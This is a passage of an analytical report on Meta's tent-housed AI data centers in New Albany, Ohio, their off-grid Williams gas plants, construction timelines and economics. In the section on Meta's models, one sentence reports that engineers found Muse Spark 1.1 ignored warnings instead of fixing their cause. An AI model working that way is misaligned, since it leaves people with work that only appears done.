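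Pandey and colleagues give two other ways to supply a 200 MW data center with the same protection: twenty-six 11 MW piston engines (286 MW in total) or nine 30 MW aeroderivatives (270 MW). Socrates South has more equipment than either, and its equipment is less uniform. Pandey and colleagues call it a "patchwork" and infer that Williams cared more about getting power quickly than about simple maintenance. That seems right, since a plant with four models needs four sets of spare parts and maintenance procedures.

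In S&P Global's *Williams to use modular gas units in early data center power projects* (2026), Jaclyn Presnal, who heads Williams's power innovation business, said many small generators also suit an off-grid site better than one large plant. If one small unit stops, the others can make up for it, but a data center that depends on a single combined-cycle plant loses its full supply if that plant has an incident. Presnal said a combined-cycle plant could still make sense for a very large site.

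### What happens when a generator fails

Williams has not published its procedure for a failure at Socrates South, but the equipment suggests how it would work. If a Titan 250 stopped without warning while the plant was supplying 200 MW, the plant would lose up to 23 MW, and the servers would need replacement power before another machine could start.

Batteries can respond almost at once. Cleanview counted 45 battery containers at each of the two plants. If they are the Tesla model it identified at Meta's data center in Bowling Green, Ohio, each plant has about 86 MW of battery power. Turbines running below full output can also produce more.

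The piston engines can reach full power within about ten minutes. Pandey and colleagues write that these engines can cover the loss of one or two turbines. After about twenty minutes, a spare turbine can take over and the engines can stop. Even if the batteries had to replace the whole 23 MW for the first ten minutes, they would supply less than 4 megawatt-hours (MWh).

For longer outages, Williams has reserved space at each plant for a mobile generator. Cleanview identifies it as a Solar SMT 130, a 16 MW industrial turbine that arrives by truck.

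Planned maintenance is easier because the operators can choose when to do it. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of Caterpillar engines, which need work on the upper part of the engine after 20,000 running hours and a major overhaul after 80,000. An engine that runs almost continuously, at 8,000 hours a year, reaches those points after two and a half years and ten years. The piston engines at Socrates South are mainly reserves, so they should take longer to get there. Turbine overhauls are more disruptive, and some suppliers shorten them by replacing the turbine's core with a reconditioned one.

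The batteries could not keep all the tents running if every generator stopped. They could supply 86 MW, less than half of the plant's 200 MW, so Meta would have to shut down the servers they couldn't power. Restarting the plant would then depend on its small diesel generators and on the Tesla batteries that, according to Measured AI, replaced some of those generators in late 2025.

### Rapid swings in demand

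AI servers are unusually hard for a small power plant to supply. When thousands of chips train a model together, they compute and pause at the same time, so demand can rise and fall by megawatts in less than a second.

The generators have to keep up with these changes. Electrical equipment in the US runs on current that alternates 60 times a second, and the speed of the generators sets this frequency. When demand suddenly rises, the generators slow down until their engines or turbines receive more fuel. The inertia of their heavy rotating parts makes them slow down more gradually. On the public grid, thousands of large generators share a jump in demand, but Socrates South has only thirty, and some of those are spares.

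xAI found out at Colossus 1 how much damage this can do. Holbrook and colleagues report that demand there jittered by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Swings at certain rhythms make the shaft between a turbine and its generator twist back and forth, as well-timed pushes build up the motion of a playground swing. This was wearing out the shafts, and xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb the swings.

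Williams plans to use batteries in the same way. Presnal said they would help with sudden changes in AI demand "to protect our mechanical equipment". The batteries can store surplus power when the chips pause and release it when the chips start calculating again, which makes the load on the turbines much steadier.

A longer drop in demand causes a different problem because, according to Holbrook and colleagues, the burners in modern turbines keep emissions low only above roughly half of full load, or about 35 percent with upgrades. The fifteen turbines at Socrates South have a combined nameplate capacity of 270 MW, so each would run at 74 percent if they shared a 200 MW load equally. If Meta stopped a large training job and demand fell to 100 MW, each would run at 37 percent, and the operators would probably have to turn some off. Restarting them takes about twenty minutes, so the batteries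 and piston engines would have to help if demand came back sooner.

Generators running together must also share the load. Solar Turbines' *Application Check Sheet* (2019), a supply document for a different order of Titan 130s, describes a digital network that lets the units do this automatically. The generators at Socrates South are harder to coordinate because they come from more than one manufacturer. Williams has not described the control system there.

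The spinning generators have an advantage over batteries in that they can produce a larger surge of current during a short circuit. A circuit breaker detects a short circuit by this surge and disconnects the faulty part. Holbrook and colleagues write that turbines and piston engines can deliver five to ten times their normal current during a short circuit, while the electronics in batteries limit them to about 1.2 to 2 times. An off-grid site with only batteries and solar panels might not produce a large enough surge to trip its breakers.

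### Can such a plant be reliable enough?

Data center customers ask for between 99.9 and 99.999 percent reliability, according to Presnal. That allows almost nine hours a year without power at the lower end and about five minutes at the upper end. Pandey and colleagues put the average for the US grid at 99.93 percent, or about six hours a year without power. Williams has not said publicly which figure applies to the Socrates plants.

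Some experienced energy developers doubt that off-grid plants can power data centers reliably. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley is building a shadow power grid for data centers* quotes Jigar Shah, who helped manage federal energy investments in the Biden administration, as saying that the companies "have not figured out" how to run these plants around the clock, even with unlimited money. Aaron Zubaty, chief executive of the energy company Eolian, objected to stringing together dozens or hundreds of small generators. Zubaty expects such untested designs to have maintenance problems, cost overruns and unplanned outages.

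The same article states that gas plants are typically down for maintenance at least a third of the year. If this were true of each generator at Socrates South, on average only 205 MW of the 307.5 MW would be available in cool weather and 172 MW on a 95 °F day, so the plant would often fall short of 200 MW even with its spare generators.

Spare units are much more effective if the generators are out less often. Suppose each generator is unavailable 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, and hot weather reduces the output of all thirty by the same proportion. The plant could then supply 200 MW about 99.5 percent of the time on 95 °F days, and more than 99.99 percent of the time when the generators can run at their nameplate ratings. The 5 percent is only an assumption, but the example shows that a plant can be quite reliable even if its individual generators are not. Scheduling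 maintenance for cooler months would help further, as would the batteries.

The weakest part of that calculation is the assumption that generators fail independently. A fault in the control system or the plant's substation, or a loss of gas, could stop many of them at once. Williams has reduced the risk of losing gas by connecting the plant's pipelines to two interstate pipelines, but spare turbines do not help if the gas does not arrive. Zubaty's criticism is more convincing here, because counting spares does not account for all the ways complicated combinations of machines can fail together.

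Holbrook and colleagues reply to the skeptics that these plants are already common. They expect about 3 GW of computing equipment in US data centers to run on behind-the-meter power by the end of 2026. They also acknowledge that talk of reliability problems in the industry is becoming more frequent. Their firm sells data to companies in this business, and Presnal works for a company that sells the power, so both have a commercial interest in the matter.

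The operating record of Socrates South is too short to settle the matter. In *Socrates South Shows the Benefits of Consumer-Regulated Electricity*, Fisher and Abi-Nader (2026), who favor off-grid plants, wrote on 30 August that the plant had just begun operating and was delivering 200 MW. That figure is probably its capacity rather than its output. Only four of the six southern tents appeared to be running then, and they would have needed about 130 MW. Unless the plant was also supplying other buildings, it had not yet carried its full load.

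### How much more gas does it burn?

The turbines at Socrates South are simple-cycle machines, which release their exhaust while it is still hot enough to boil water. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to make steam, which drives a second turbine and generator. Pandey and colleagues write that this makes a plant 50 to 80 percent more efficient.

Engineers measure fuel use by heat rate, the number of British thermal units (Btu) of fuel a plant burns to produce a kilowatt-hour of electricity. A plant that turned all of its fuel into electricity would need 3,412 Btu. Pandey and colleagues give about 6,000 to 7,000 Btu for a combined-cycle plant.

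Williams has not published a heat rate for Socrates South, but the plant's emissions figures allow a rough estimate. Measured AI gives its potential greenhouse gas emissions as 1,514,024 tons a year, which is normally the amount a plant would release if it ran at full power all year. Burning natural gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million Btu, so the plant would burn about 25.9 trillion Btu of gas a year. At 307.5 MW, it would produce about 2.7 billion kilowatt-hours in that time, for a heat rate of about 9,600 Btu per kilowatt-hour.

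For a constant load of 200 MW, the comparison looks like this:

| | Socrates South, estimated | Combined-cycle plant |
|---|---|---|
| Heat rate, Btu per kilowatt-hour | 9,600 | 6,500 |
| Gas burned per hour | 1.92 billion Btu | 1.3 billion Btu |
| Gas burned per year | 16.8 trillion Btu | 11.4 trillion Btu |
| Share of the gas's energy that becomes electricity | 36% | 52% |

Socrates South would burn about 48 percent more gas than a combined-cycle plant for the same electricity. The difference could be larger. Using the plant's hot-weather output of 258 MW gives a heat rate of about 11,500 Btu per kWh, which means 76 percent more gas. Turbines are also less efficient at part load, and an off-grid plant often has to run that way to keep some capacity in reserve. The 52 percent efficiency used for the combined-cycle plant is lower than the 60 percent that the best ones reach, partly because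 manufacturers' figures usually leave out the heat that water vapor carries away in the exhaust.

At an assumed gas price of $4 per million Btu, the extra 5.4 trillion Btu would cost about $22 million a year. Buyers wait several years for large combined-cycle turbines, and building the plant takes about two more. Presnal said that Williams was looking at ways to recover waste heat from its smaller turbines, so the Socrates plants might become more efficient later.

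### The contract and the next plant

A Williams subsidiary called Will-Power OH builds and operates the Socrates plants. Meta does not own them, but its subsidiary Sidecat uses all of the electricity. The ten-year agreement includes an option to extend, according to Cleanview, which cites a Williams earnings call from November 2025. Williams also arranges the gas supply through its marketing business.

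POWER magazine's *New 200-MW Gas-Fired Plant in Ohio Will Power Meta Data Center* put the cost of both plants at about $1.6 billion. Measured AI gives the same figure for Socrates South alone, which is probably a misreading. Pandey and colleagues estimate that industrial turbines cost $1,500 to $1,800 per kilowatt, including installation. At that price, the two plants' 615 MW of generators would cost $0.9 billion to $1.1 billion. The remaining $500 million to $700 million could plausibly pay for batteries, substations and pipelines, but $1.6 billion would be hard to explain for a single plant.

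Marcellus Drilling News' *Williams Sells 49% of Five Ohio Gas-Fired Power Plants for $5.34B* (2026) reported in July that a group led by Blackstone's credit and insurance business was investing $5.34 billion in five Williams power projects in Ohio. The two original Socrates plants together count as one of the five projects.

The ten-year term may reflect an expectation that Meta will eventually use the grid. Cleanview suggests that Meta will probably connect the gas-powered buildings to it once the agreement expires. Presnal said connecting such plants to the grid was an important part of Williams's long-term strategy. A connection would give Meta the outside backup that the Socrates plants now lack.

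Socrates the Younger, another of the five projects, is a third plant for Meta at New Albany. The siting board has approved it at 250 MW, with 116 MW of batteries to handle changes in demand and unplanned outages, according to Knox Pages. It will stand on 109 acres at the corner of Clover Valley Road and Harrison Road and, like the first two, will be off-grid.

Will-Power OH's *Notice of Proposed Major Utility Facility* originally described a much larger battery than the approved 116 MW one. It was to be 339 MW and 678 MWh, enough to run at full power for two hours. The company may have reduced the battery before the board approved the plant, or the two figures may measure different things. The approved 116 MW is 46 percent of the plant's generating capacity, close to the estimated 43 percent at Socrates South. Holbrook and colleagues cite a Liberty Energy executive who gave a similar average,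 50 percent, for that supplier's data center customers.

Will-Power's notice describes the new plant as simple-cycle, so it will probably burn gas about as inefficiently as the first two. It is unclear from the notice which turbines Williams will install. Williams (2026) has proposed another simple-cycle plant nearby, called Neo, with 500 MW of generators and 260 MW of batteries. Neo would have 27 turbines but only four piston engines, according to *Tell the Ohio Power Siting Board* (Becker, 2026), an appeal against the project. That design would depend far less on fast-starting engines than Socrates South's, and would need its batteries and running turbines to cover most sudden failures.

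## How long does it take before the tents do any computing?

The tents at New Albany take roughly 14 to 18 months from the start of work to running servers. The "three months" in the Tom's Hardware headline is about right for the shell alone. Crews then have to install transformers, cooling machinery, network equipment and racks, and the tent needs electricity. Some of this work overlaps, but computing can't start until the slowest part is done, which for most of the tents has been the power plant.

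### How Epoch AI dates the work

Meta has not published start and finish dates for each tent. Epoch AI has the most detailed public record, which combines satellite images with regulatory filings, land use maps and a model that estimates a building's power from its cooling equipment.

Epoch AI's analysts have to judge from outside whether a building is working. In October 2025 they judged the first conventional building operational because little construction work remained and there were cars in the main parking lot. In January 2026 they judged five buildings operational because all the equipment was in place, the ground was paved and most of the construction machinery had gone. They had earlier estimated when one building became operational by adding a standard interval to the date of its roof.

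Satellite images are often months apart, and each shows only what had happened by that day, so any duration calculated from the record is a range. Epoch AI's estimate of IT power at Prometheus rises from 76 MW on 14 October 2025 to 368 MW on 18 January 2026, but several buildings may have started up at different times between those dates.

Ordinary images also don't reliably show whether a finished tent is in use. Epoch AI inferred that four of the six southern tents were running on 31 August 2026 because infrared drone video from a company called RAAD showed that their roof vents were warm.

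In the same video, turbines with a combined nameplate capacity of 138.8 MW appeared to be running at Socrates South, enough for four tents at full load. Epoch AI points out that this is 69 percent of 200 MW, close to the 67 percent of tents with warm vents. The comparison is rough, because the plant's generators add up to well over 200 MW and turbines can run below full output. The vents and turbines both indicate that four tents were drawing power, but not whether the servers were training a model or still being tested.

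### From bare ground to a roof

Epoch AI expects each of the three groups of six tents to get its electricity from a different Socrates plant. The two northern groups lie side by side.

| | Southern six | Northwestern six | Northeastern six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of work | Probably April–June 2025 | Land clearing around 1 June 2025 | By 12 March 2026 |
| Shells | Five complete by 18 May 2026 | Five roofs by 18 January 2026, the sixth by 31 August | Five roofs by 18 May 2026, the sixth by 31 August |
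| Power plant | Socrates South, in service late July 2026 | Socrates North, online by 2 November 2026 | Socrates the Younger, due in the second half of 2028 |
| Servers running | Four tents by 31 August 2026, two projected for 30 November | Projected for 30 November 2026 | Projected for 1 July 2028 |

The northeastern tents are the best test of the three-month claim. Epoch AI does not mention them in its entry for 18 January 2026 but reports in its entry for 12 March that work had begun, and by 18 May five of the six had roofs. If Meta started after the January image, it put up five shells in at most four months, so three months is quite plausible.

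The northwestern tents took longer, but their time is counted from the start of land clearing. Epoch AI saw one finished roof on 14 October 2025, four and a half months after clearing began, and five on 18 January 2026, after seven and a half months. Some of that time must have gone into leveling the ground and preparing the floors. So three months is a reasonable figure for putting up a frame and roof on prepared land, but too short for a project that still has to clear and prepare the land.

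### Filling the tents

Installing the equipment takes at least several more months. Five of the southern tents had partly installed equipment beside them on 18 January 2026. Crews were still working around them on 18 May, and four were running by 31 August. The southern tents therefore took between four and seven and a half months to go from the first visible equipment to the first evidence of working servers, or longer if the equipment had arrived well before the January image.

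Nobody outside Meta can measure this stage precisely, because the fabric hides the racks and an empty tent looks the same from a satellite as one full of servers waiting for power. It is therefore hard to say how much of the delay at any one tent comes from construction, late chip deliveries or the power plant.

### Did the rest of the first twelve start in November?

In an entry last updated on 2 October, Epoch AI projected that the two idle southern tents and all six northwestern ones would be operational by 30 November 2026. They would add about 205 MW of IT power and bring the cluster to 676 MW. The projected date depended on Williams finishing its first two plants.

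Williams did finish them. On 8 September, drone images showed a full set of turbines at Socrates North, none of them running. On 2 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Williams Companies Beats Q3 2026 Revenue by 10%, Eyes Upper EBITDA Range* (2026) reported that Williams's chief executive, Chad Zamarin, had cited the Socrates project "coming fully online ahead of schedule". The next day, the headline of a note on Morningstar's *Williams Companies Inc Analysis* page also mentioned power projects entering service.

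Whether the plant was early depends on which schedule one uses. Epoch AI's source documents gave dates from the third quarter of 2026 to "late 2026", and in August Williams (2026) promised the second phase for the fourth quarter. The plant was online by 2 November, which was early for a target of November or late 2026 but late for the third quarter.

There is no comparable evidence that the servers in the remaining eight tents have started. On 19 October, Lee and colleagues wrote that Prometheus "today" included rapid deployment structures, which confirms that Meta was using some of the tents but not how many. They also said the first phase of the cluster was complete, but didn't list the buildings in it. Since the power arrived about four weeks before Epoch AI's target date, at least some of the eight were probably running by the end of November. Confirming this would take another infrared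 flight or a statement from Meta.

### A conflict over when the work began

Cleanview's newsletter gives permit dates of April to June 2026 for the start of five tents, which are hard to reconcile with the equipment that stood beside five tents in January 2026. That month's issue of Data Centre Magazine included a picture, credited to Meta, of tents at Prometheus in New Albany, and SemiAnalysis had described the design with satellite images in July 2025.

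The simplest explanation is that the permits date from April to June 2025 and that Thomas, or someone preparing the text, wrote the wrong year. The five tents would then be the southern ones. The 2025 dates also fit the rest of the newsletter better. Thomas wrote that construction of the two gas plants began "about a year ago", which would be around June 2025. A start in spring 2025 and an opening in summer 2026 would match his claim that the tents helped halve the building time.

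Thomas could instead have meant the five northeastern tents that had roofs by 18 May 2026. The number and year fit, but the months fit less well, because work on that group was already visible on 12 March and a tent with a roof in mid-May can't have been started in June. This reading is still possible, since a city might issue a building permit after the first groundwork, and a later permit might cover only electrical work. But Thomas linked the tents to the first two Socrates plants, while Epoch AI expects the northeastern group to wait for the third.

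Another account is weak evidence for the southern group. *Meta краде тактику у Tesla та будує центри обробки даних у наметах* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a TechCrunch story about Thomas's findings, says that Meta had built six tents with 200 MW of gas turbines nearby. There are six tents beside Socrates South, but Socrates North is also a 200 MW plant and is due to serve six tents, so this does not settle the question.

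The permits themselves would show the year, but Thomas's newsletter gives no permit numbers, addresses or exact dates to identify them. Until someone matches the permits to particular tents, 2025 is the more likely year, and the newsletter's dates are too uncertain to show how fast Meta builds.

### Waiting for power

Williams took much longer to build the first power plant than Meta took to build a shell. The plans were public before the land clearing for the northern tents. Marcellus Drilling News reported on 1 April 2025 that proposals for Socrates North and South were on their way (*Williams Subsidiary Unveils Plans for Gas-Fired Power Plant in Ohio*, 2025). Fisher and Abi-Nader date the first filings with the siting board to March 2025 and count 17 months until the plant came online, about three for permits and 14 for construction.

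The finish date depends on which event one counts. Zamarin said on Williams's earnings call in early August 2026 that the first phase had entered service "last week", which means late July, about 16 months after the first filing. The ribbon-cutting came in late August. He put the time at "under 18 months since commercialization", presumably counting from the agreement with Meta.

In satellite images from October 2025, Epoch AI could see only outlines where the turbines would go. It counted seven turbines at Socrates South on 18 January 2026 and ten on 12 March, and Cleanview counted all fifteen in April. The plant took about three more months to enter service. Williams also had to bring in fuel through a new pipeline roughly 20 miles long, according to S&P Global. An image showing all the turbines in place therefore doesn't mean that the plant can supply power.

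The order of events suggests that the power plant determined when the southern tents could start running. Five shells were complete by mid-May, the plant entered service in late July, and four tents were running by 31 August, at most about five weeks after the plant started. This is not conclusive, because crews were still working around the tents in May and might not have finished much earlier even if power had been available.

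Power was not the only limit. The other two southern tents still had dark vents at the end of August, even though Socrates South could already deliver 200 MW, enough for all six tents. Epoch AI's projection ties their start-up to the completion of the power plants, but Williams had announced on 3 August that Socrates South was complete. Unfinished equipment, missing servers or a gradual start-up better explain the delay.

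The northwestern tents are a clearer case, because five of them had roofs by 18 January 2026 but Socrates North did not start running until some time between 8 September and 2 November. The shells therefore stood for at least seven and a half months before the plant could supply them with power. Judging by the southern tents, Meta would have needed several of those months to install equipment anyway. It could probably have spent a few more months on the buildings without delaying the servers, but not the extra year or more that a slow conventional building might need.

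The northeastern tents may have to wait longest. The Socrates the Younger gas plant is due to start service in the second half of 2028, according to Argus Media's *Williams to supply gas, power to meet Ohio demand* (2026). Epoch AI therefore projects that these six tents, with room for about 154 MW of servers, will start on 1 July 2028. Five of them had roofs in May 2026. If so, shells that each took at most four months to build will have waited more than two years for electricity. Meta put up those roofs before the state approved the plant. Farm and Dairy's *Ohio Power Siting Board approves fifth natural gas power plant* (2026) reported the approval on 30 June, at least six weeks after the roofs were up.

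The northeastern shells were ready long before their expected power plant. It would be odd for Meta to put them up quickly and then leave them empty for two years, so it may plan to use another source of power, such as temporary generators, a grid connection or spare output from the first two plants. None of these alternatives has appeared in the public record. Epoch AI calls its date conservative, but the date assumes that the third plant will power the third group of tents, which Meta has not publicly confirmed.

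A grid connection might have taken longer still. Fisher and Abi-Nader write that data centers can wait six to ten years for electric service. They also give a typical permitting time of 7.4 years for gas projects in PJM, the grid region that includes Ohio, but that figure is for power plants that want to sell to the grid, so it isn't directly comparable. As advocates of off-grid power, they have reason to pick the longest waits. Even so, Socrates South would take much less than six years, the low end of their range.

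### Comparison with conventional buildings

If the northwestern tents started in November 2026, they took 17 to 18 months from land clearing to operation. Thomas says the first five buildings at New Albany took two to three years, so the tents took between a quarter and a half less time. The "half" applies only to the slowest of those buildings. The real saving could be larger, because Thomas does not say whether the two to three years include clearing the land or installing servers.

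Epoch AI records a slower example at Prometheus. Land clearing for the first two buildings it lists there began on 14 April 2022, and it judged one of them operational on 14 October 2025. Those three and a half years are close to the four that Mark Zuckerberg mentioned when he explained the tents. But the record has no entries between April 2022 and June 2025, and a pause or a change of design may account for some of the time. Lee and colleagues write that New Albany was still a conventional site running web traffic two years ago, before Meta reworked it for AI.

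Other companies have built data centers without tents faster than Meta built its older ones. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) write in *xAI's Colossus 2* that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI needed 15 months for about 200 MW. They count only until the data center is ready, and note that the GPUs start working some time after that. Adding a few months would bring the total to about a year and a half, about the same as for the northwestern tents, so a large AI data center can evidently be running that soon without tents.

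### What xAI did in 122 days, and in 19

xAI has set the fastest times, and they explain much of the industry's interest in speed. Each of its well-known figures covers a different part of the work.

| Project | Counted from | Counted to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, first conventional building | Land clearing | Judged operational | 42 months |
| Prometheus, northwestern tents | Land clearing | Projected operation | 17–18 months |
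| Prometheus, four southern tents | Permits, if from April–June 2025 | Servers seen running | 14–17 months |
| Colossus 2, first 200 MW | Purchase of a warehouse | Cooling equipment in place | 5.5 months |
| Colossus 1 | Start of work in an existing factory | Cluster complete | 122 days |
| Colossus 1, servers only | First rack on the floor | Start of training | 19 days |

xAI housed Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory of 785,000 square feet, so when Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that xAI erected it "from scratch in 122 days", that is true of the computing equipment but not of the building. As Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell* points out, the factory already had a floor designed for manufacturing, loading bays for freight and the right industrial zoning. Most of the first year of a typical project on empty land goes into leveling, foundations, steel and walls.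 xAI skipped that work, so it needed almost no time for a shell.

Nvidia, which supplied the chips, announced in October 2024 that it and xAI had built the facility and the supercomputer in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. The 19 days don't include work on the building, the power supply or the cooling, so Tom's Hardware was wrong to report that xAI had built a data center in that time. Nor were all 100,000 chips necessarily working by the nineteenth day, since training can begin on part of a cluster.

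The 19 days do indicate, though, how fast servers can start once everything else is ready. They are consistent with the southern tents, where four were running within about five weeks of the plant entering service. Getting racks to work seems to take weeks, while the power supply takes more than a year.

xAI began Colossus 2 on 7 March 2025, when it bought a warehouse of a million square feet. By 22 August, less than six months later, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had counted 119 chillers there, enough to cool about 200 MW, or some 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. That is about the capacity of one Socrates plant. Some racks had arrived in July, but Ontiveros and colleagues expected xAI to have the cluster fully training large models only early the next year, about ten months or more after it bought the warehouse.

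xAI shortened the wait for power as well as the construction. It bought a former Duke Energy power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and rented turbines from companies that already owned them. Mississippi regulators let it run turbines there for up to 12 months without a permit. By September 2025 seven turbines of 35 MW each were operating, and power lines connected the site to the warehouse. Williams, by contrast, waited for the siting board's approval and then spent more than a year building Socrates South on a new site.

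Meta took about as long to get its first tents running as Williams took to permit and build Socrates South, the plant that powers them. Meta could have saved the few months it spent on each shell if it had had a finished warehouse at New Albany, but the servers would still have had to wait for the plant. To match xAI's pace, Meta would also have needed immediately available turbines and permission to run them.

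## Why would a company put billions of dollars of chips in tents?

Supporters of tents argue that a few extra months of computing are worth more than a better building. The chips in one tent cost an estimated $700 million to $800 million, out of about $1 billion for everything in it, so a cheaper or sturdier shell would barely change the total. Chips also lose value while they sit idle, because Nvidia keeps releasing faster ones, and a grid connection can take years.

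Thomas makes this case in his study of data centers that generate their own electricity. Because the most efficient gas turbines are hard to get, developers buy whatever they can. One placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, which had never sold power-generating equipment. "Speed to power is all that developers care about," Thomas writes. He estimates that an AI data center can earn $10–12 million per megawatt a year, so the millions of dollars lost to wasted fuel are small by comparison.

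### What a month's delay costs

At Thomas's rate, a tent with 26 MW of IT power would earn $260–312 million a year. The table compares a month of that revenue with two costs. The first is depreciation, assuming the chips lose their value evenly over either five years or three. The second is the tent's share of the extra gas that Socrates South burns compared with a combined-cycle plant, assuming gas costs $4 per million Btu.

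| One 26 MW tent | Per month |
|---|---|
| Revenue at Thomas's rate | $22–26 million |
| Depreciation of the chips over five years | $12–13 million |
| Depreciation of the chips over three years | $19–22 million |
| Extra fuel | about $0.3 million |

If the chips are in place but can't run, Meta loses the month's revenue, less the electricity and other running costs it saves. Depreciation shouldn't be added to that loss, because the revenue pays for the chips.

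A delay costs much less if Meta has not yet bought the chips. Writing off the whole $1 billion over five years costs about $17 million a month, which leaves a monthly profit of $5–9 million before electricity and staff. If Meta bought the chips a month later and opened the tent a month later, it would lose only that month's profit. The margin is also thin. At Thomas's rate, a tent needs more than three years to earn back its cost, so a tent whose equipment was worthless after three years would lose money even if it opened on time.

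The extra fuel is a small cost by comparison, but Meta pays it for as long as the plant runs. Over the ten-year contract, it adds up to about $36 million per tent, or roughly six weeks of the tent's revenue. Building the plants costs more. Two Socrates plants cost $1.6 billion in total and are shared among twelve tents, which works out to about $133 million per tent, or five to six months of revenue. Only part of that is the cost of getting power sooner, since Meta would have to pay for grid electricity too.

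A tent that starts operating six months sooner than a conventional building earns an extra $130–156 million. By this estimate, the earlier start is worth the cost if three assumptions hold.

A month's delay loses Meta a month of computing only if it shortens the chips' working life by a month. If Meta would run the chips until they broke, it would get that month back at the end, though an hour of computing on old chips would probably be worth less by then.

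A tent also helps only if the building shell would otherwise be the last thing to finish. If the site still lacks other equipment or power, finishing the roof earlier brings in no extra revenue.

Finally, someone has to buy the computing at that price, and deals made in 2026 suggest that customers would. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus, according to *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (Constantin, 2026). Kan and colleagues put SpaceX's combined sales to Anthropic and Google at $26 billion a year. Thomas counted 1,498 MW of gas turbines at the two Colossus sites. Even if all of that capacity powered rented chips, the two customers would be paying about $17 million per megawatt a year, well above Thomas's range. The comparison is rough, because turbine capacity is not IT power and the sites may also draw on the grid.

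Meta uses most of its computing itself, so there is no market price for what a month of that computing is worth to the company. It could be worth more than the rental price if it helps Meta catch up with its competitors, or much less if few people use the resulting models.

### Why Meta was in a hurry

Meta began using tents while trying to recover from the failure of Llama 4, a family of AI models it released in April 2025. The models were received so poorly that Kan and colleagues call the release "disastrous". Zuckerberg then rebuilt the company's AI organization as Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta put $14.3 billion into the data company Scale AI. Kan and colleagues think it did so mainly to hire Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, and its best researchers. Meta offered other researchers pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Kan and colleagues list the tents as part of the same effort.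 The researchers could do little without chips, and the Scale AI investment alone cost as much as about fourteen tents.

The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. It trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese models that anyone could download, on most benchmarks. Kan and colleagues briefly tested its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, that summer and rated it about equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for general agent work. Some of their engineers found that it ignored warnings instead of fixing the cause, and they moved none of their own work to it. Kan and colleagues still thought Meta had the best chance of catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic, because it was on course to have enough data, talent and computing, but they didn't expect this before the end of 2026.

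In mid-October Meta released Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model, meaning one that competes with the best available. Meta trained it at Prometheus, but only four of the eighteen tents were running by the end of August, so Muse Wonder is weak evidence that the tents made a difference.

In October 2025, Zuckerberg said Meta was "aggressively front-loading" capacity so that it would be ready if AI reached important milestones early, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates*. On this view, it is worse to have too little computing power when those milestones arrive than too much beforehand. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that near-term capacity is generally worth more than long-term capacity, and that Meta was planning for as much as possible in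 2026 and 2027. A building that is ready in 2026 suits that plan even if it's less reliable than one that opens in 2028.

The tents are a modest part of Meta's spending. Its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure, the money it puts into long-lived assets such as servers and buildings, was $125–145 billion in April and $135–145 billion by October. Eighteen tents at $1 billion each would take up about an eighth of that if Meta paid for them all in one year. With its first-quarter results, Meta (2026) attributed its forecast to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, extra data center costs for later years. Higher component prices make the shell an even smaller share of the total cost and make idle equipment more expensive.

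### Power that comes late

Putting up the shell quickly doesn't help if there is no electricity for it, and on-site gas plants can be late too. Thomas gives two examples. New Mexico blocked a pipeline that was to fuel a 2.45 GW plant for an OpenAI and Oracle data center, which he now expects to miss its 2027 opening. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW plant. Seven of the nine installments of computing that Nebius has promised Microsoft under a $17.4 billion contract depend on that plant.

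At New Albany, the northwestern tents had to wait for their power plant, and the northeastern tents may have to wait until 2028, so building these two groups quickly has probably saved little or no time so far.

Zuckerberg conceded on the July call that Meta gets no value from its data centers until they are online. The spending plans Li described partly address this problem. For 2028 and beyond, Meta is securing land and power and building data centers and networks, but it will decide on chips and other expensive items later. Data centers last longer than chips, so Meta risks less by building them ahead of demand.

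The reply works for an empty tent, which ties up far less money than a full one and is useful to have ready if the power arrives early. Filling one of the northeastern tents with chips in June 2026 and leaving them unused until July 2028 would cost about $300 million in depreciation, assuming the chips last five years. Meta would therefore have good reason to keep the northeastern tents empty for now.

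### Did Meta need the capacity so soon?

At the annual shareholder meeting in May 2026, Zuckerberg said that companies approached Meta almost every week to buy computing for more than it had paid. He said Meta had not sold any because it had a use for it, but could sell if it ever felt it had overbuilt. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure* (2026) reported these remarks in July, along with the news that Meta was discussing such a deal with Anthropic.

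Two weeks earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Meta was building a business to sell excess AI computing. The business would compete with Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*). If Zuckerberg's test from May still applied, Meta had built too much, and the case for rushing servers into tents would be much weaker.

The Anthropic talks were at an early stage. They concerned capacity at a Meta data center in Georgia, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic ведёт переговоры с Meta об аренде её вычислительных мощностей* (2026), so they did not involve the Ohio tents. The New York Times reported that the deal could be worth up to $10 billion over two years, a figure that CNN's source called speculative. At Thomas's rate, $5 billion a year would rent 417–500 MW, about as much as all of Prometheus had running in late summer. No agreement appears to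 have become public since.

In *Meta's cloud compute dreams* (Gioino, 2026), Mark Douglas, who runs the advertising company MNTN, doubted that Meta could make a good business of renting out data center capacity. He said that very few customers can use raw capacity, and that renting it out in smaller pieces means competing with established cloud companies. He also expected US data centers to look unattractive within two years, because Saudi Arabia is building large ones with much cheaper power. If he is right about prices, Thomas's rate won't last, and a tent that needs more than three years to pay for itself may never do so.

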